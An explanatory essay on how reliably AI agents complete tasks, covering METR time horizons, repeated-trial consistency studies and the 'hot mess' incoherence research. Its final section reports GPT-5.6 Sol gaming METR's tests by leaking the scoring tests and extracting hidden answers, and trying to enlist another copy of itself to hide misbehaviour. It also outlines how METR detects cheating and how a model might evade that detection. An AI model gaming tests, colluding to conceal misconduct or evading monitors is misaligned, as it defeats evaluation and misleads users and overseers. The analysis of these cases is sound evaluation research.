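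The recent values are very uncertain. Lee reports that METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could help locate the limit of its abilities.

Newer models have longer horizons on the same set of tasks. This is an empirical finding, whereas it is true by definition that a model with a longer horizon succeeds at longer tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This supports the claim that more capable models succeed more reliably when the tasks stay the same, at least for well-defined software tasks.

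### Why is the 80 per cent horizon so short?

METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 on its original set of tasks in December 2025 and found a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, then a record. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

Some gap is unavoidable, because errors compound over a long task. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work. If it finishes half of all 289-minute tasks, its chance of finishing a task of *t* minutes is (½)^(*t*/289). This equals 80 per cent when *t* is 0.32 × 289, or about 93 minutes. The ratio between the 80 per cent and 50 per cent task lengths is 0.32 for any constant failure rate. For Opus 4.5 it was 27/289, or 0.09, so the model failed at short tasks more often than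 we would expect from its record on long ones.

One likely reason is that tasks differ in more than length. Suppose that, at every length, 16 per cent of tasks were impossible for the model, and that it had a constant failure rate on the rest. Its success rate would start at 84 per cent for the shortest tasks and soon drop below 80 as tasks got longer, which gives a ratio of 0.09. Other mixtures of tasks would fit equally well.

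METR's data for GPT-5 show this kind of variation. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50 per cent horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps with only some of the failures. But a user who learns which tasks the model always completes can rely on it for those, even though its average success rate on tasks of this length is about 50 per cent.

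The gap may have narrowed since. Mythos had horizons of about 4 and 16 hours, a ratio of 0.25. But these estimates are uncertain, and if the true 50 per cent horizon were 30 hours rather than 16, the ratio would be 0.13. METR had also switched to a larger set of tasks by then. This probably matters less, because when METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the larger set, the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error.

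Many uses need a success rate far above 80 per cent. Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50 per cent success "does not address reliable performance", and that nobody knows whether the curves at 95 or 99 per cent will keep rising. METR replies that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects a similar trend at 99 per cent because the trends at 50 and 80 per cent are similar to each other.

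That may be right about the trend, but the length of task that models can complete 99 per cent of the time is still almost unknown. For Opus 4.5, an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the two points, with task length on a logarithmic scale, gives about 7 seconds. A constant failure rate with the same 50 per cent horizon would give 4 minutes.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several ways METR's tasks differ from most jobs, all of which METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize a single mistake. This last difference matters most for reliability. A model that deletes the wrong file and then restores it can still pass the test, but at a company the same mistake could harm customers who needed the file in the meantime.

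Naam compares the benchmark with figures OpenAI and Google have published on tasks inside their own companies. He estimates an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks set by researchers and for errors in the model's tools. Forecasts based on the models' general capability scores gave horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

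Part of this gap arises because METR measures a task's length by timing skilled people who are new to it, and Naam says that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of three or four to explain. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew between June and October 2026, though far more slowly than the forecasts implied. The comparison with earlier months is imperfect, since researchers may give better models harder work. Still, the figures suggest that benchmark gains reflect some improvement in real work, even though they can greatly overstate it.

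### The same task five times

A system's average success rate across many tasks doesn't show whether it would succeed again at a task it has just completed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested this by running each task five times on each of 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

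The tasks came from two existing tests, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the model handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the others.

They scored *outcome consistency* on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded:

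| Successes out of five | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

All the models had low average scores, and models that could solve a task often failed at it on another attempt. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of success and its attempts are independent, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but succeed all five times only 33 per cent of the time. A developer who reports the best of five attempts will therefore mislead users about what to expect.

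Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their attempts vary more. The scoring could also produce this result, because a model that fails every attempt at a task gets a perfect consistency score. Suppose an old model fails a task five times out of five and its successor succeeds three times out of five. The successor's consistency falls from 1 to 0.04, although it reaches the goal more often. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to keep consistency separate from ability, so low consistency isn't evidence against the fixed-task claim.

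Besides consistency, the overall reliability score includes *robustness*, how much of its success rate a model keeps when conditions change, and *predictability*, how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. This score improved only slightly over 24 months, even though the models became much more accurate. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

Results varied across the parts of the score. Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail a fifth of the time or changed the format of data, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Recent models judged their average chance of success more accurately than older ones, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. They also committed fewer rule violations, such as making unauthorised changes. The researchers left these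 violations out of the overall score because one disastrous action can matter more than a good average.

The study covers only two tests, each with a single set-up for connecting the model to its tools. Rabanser and colleagues also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' word choice wherever the settings allowed, so users with ordinary settings may see even less consistency.

### The survey behind the "hot mess" theory

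These results concern how often systems succeed. The consistency claim is that more capable systems also waste and undo less of their own work. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite in his "hot mess" theory, which holds that agents tend to behave less coherently as they become more intelligent. He argued that people are the most intelligent creatures we know of, yet they constantly sabotage themselves.

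He tested the idea by surveying people he knew with a background in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them made a list of 60 machine learning models, living things, well-known people and organisations. Five others sorted the list by intelligence, and six more sorted it by coherence. Nobody rated both or knew the hypothesis. Among living things, organisations and machine learning models alike, the entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent.

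Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study of subjective opinions from a small group of similar people. The raters broadly agreed about intelligence but had very different ideas about coherence. He had described coherence in three ways: pursuing a single fixed utility function, having consistent goals, and not undermining oneself. Someone can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. For example, a person with a job, three children and a garden has no single simple goal, but may pursue all their goals efficiently.

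Simple creatures may also look coherent because people see them only in situations where their habits work. Someone who had never watched an entomologist move the sphex wasp's prey would probably rate the wasp as highly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but that people understand less of what crows do.

Even if the theory is true, smarter agents could still be better at reaching their goals. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. Suppose one agent has a capability of 10 and applies 90 per cent of it coherently, while another has a capability of 100 and applies half of it coherently. Their effective capabilities are 9 and 50, so the second agent achieves far more even though it wastes a larger share of its capability.

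### How much of a model's error is random?

Sohl-Dickstein later worked on a way to measure this in language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same question at least 30 times and divided their error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how widely its answers scatter around that average. A student who always writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia shows bias, while one who names a different city each time shows mostly variance. *Incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

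We can work this out by hand for SWE-bench, which tests models' fixes for faults in real software. Suppose a model's fixes pass a certain test in 40 per cent of attempts. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.4, which is 0.6 short of the target of 1. The squared bias is 0.6² = 0.36, the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the incoherence is 0.24/(0.36 + 0.24), or 40 per cent.

If a model passes a test with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its incoherence, the variance divided by the error, equals its pass rate, *p*. A model that passes the test 95 per cent of the time therefore has an incoherence of 95 per cent. Over many tests, incoherence is roughly the chance that a failed repair would pass if the model tried again.

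Incoherence can therefore rise while a system becomes more reliable. Here are two models with invented numbers:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| New model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |

The new model has a quarter of the old model's error, and its variance is also lower. Its incoherence more than doubled only because its bias fell faster than its variance.

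### Longer reasoning, harder questions and bigger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Besides SWE-bench, they used multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and questions about the model's own attitudes to safety. In one extreme example, Sonnet 4 changed its answer almost every time it was asked a question about being disconnected.

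The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This could be because harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also split attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half. The halves were about equally accurate, but the longer one was clearly more incoherent.

That comparison controls for difficulty but doesn't show that long reasoning causes the scatter. A critic pointed out that some questions may allow a plausible long argument for several answers but a plausible short argument for only one. The pattern would then come partly from the questions. Changing models' settings to let them reason for longer made most of them more accurate and slightly less incoherent.

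On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. They were also less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were as incoherent as smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while larger versions of Meta's Llama 3 were not more incoherent on the hardest questions. These results are all compatible with larger models being more reliable on hard questions, as the invented numbers show.

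Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function step by step. Larger models ended up closer to that point. Their bias fell faster than their variance as size increased, and the researchers take this to mean that the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there consistently. However, the models always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so the variance came from different starting points and not from repeated attempts from the same point.

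Variance is easy to reduce if a system can try again. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. If we averaged six answers from the new model in the table, its variance would fall from 0.06 to 0.01, which would bring its error to 0.05 and its incoherence to 20 per cent. Averaging doesn't help when an agent has already done something it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a database.

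### What the critics dispute

Much of the criticism concerns the word "incoherence". In ordinary language, an incoherent agent undermines its own goals. By the paper's measure, even a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent, while a nearly perfect program can be very incoherent if its few remaining errors are random. Critics complained that the paper and an accompanying blog post used the everyday meaning to draw conclusions about advanced AI.

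Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this. They acknowledged that they had studied only whether a model's errors agree across attempts, not how many errors it makes or whether its errors within one attempt fit together. In the revised blog post, they write of incoherence in *errors* and say they care mainly about what errors look like, not how often they occur.

Critics also accused the researchers of overemphasizing the experiments in which larger models were more incoherent, when incoherence fell or stayed the same in most of the others. The researchers replied that the overall conclusion depends on how much weight each experiment gets. The revised post describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent, which seems fair. It still presents the effect of long reasoning as the most robust finding.

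The most important objection here is that a model can be biased without pursuing a wrong goal. A model that always gets a chemistry question wrong may have the goal of answering correctly but have learned the chemistry incorrectly. Hägele and colleagues count this as bias, which they compare to systematic misalignment, or consistently pursuing something other than what the developers intended. Everitt and colleagues also had to separate a model's abilities from its goals in their tower experiments. Without that separation, the balance of bias and variance is weak evidence about a model's goals.

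Random behaviour can also serve a goal. The best way to play rock, paper, scissors against a good opponent is to choose at random, so a perfect player's moves would vary from game to game. This matters less for the SWE-bench results, because Hägele and colleagues measured which tests a repair passed. Two different repairs that passed every test would add no variance.

They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. They offer this as one piece of evidence, but it is weak because the models are now old and most of the tasks were short questions with known answers. They also believe that the training goal closely matched the intended one on their tasks. Where the two goals differ, they expect bias to become the main problem as models improve.

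### Which goal did GPT-5.6 Sol reach?

METR found this kind of mismatch in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

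The 50 per cent horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of what the model can do. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you are in boots. Based on other test results and the long-term trend, METR believes the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

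The highest and lowest figures come from judging the same attempts against different goals. GPT-5.6 Sol was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 at solving the task within the rules, but more than twenty times better than that at getting a submission marked as correct. We can't say how reliably it reached its goal without first deciding which goal we mean.

The cheating is evidence that the model's goal was simply a high score, but METR notes that the wording of tasks and instructions can also affect how often models cheat. A model might misunderstand which methods are allowed, or treat passing the tests as what the user asked for. It might also prefer to solve the task properly and cheat only when it gets stuck.

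Kenton and colleagues' approach suggests how to test why a model uses a trick to raise its score. Testers could tell the model that the trick would make the submission worthless to the user, even though it would still raise the score. A model that had misunderstood the rules should then stop using the trick. In other runs, testers could let the model discover that the trick no longer affected the score. A model that used it only to get a high score should then stop, if it had time to adapt.

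METR's rule of scoring every cheat as a failure may also underestimate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, because the model may have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. But the rule makes sense for measuring how often the model will do the assigned work, since a user gains nothing from a program that passes the tests without doing its job.

The rule works only if METR notices the cheating. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious attempts, which people then review. Any missed cheating counts as success. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and was often aware of its situation. OpenAI also shared incidents in which the model had tried to enlist another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore says that it might become more worried if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, because the model might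 have learned to evade detection. Undetected cheating would raise that model's measured horizon even if it solved no more tasks honestly.
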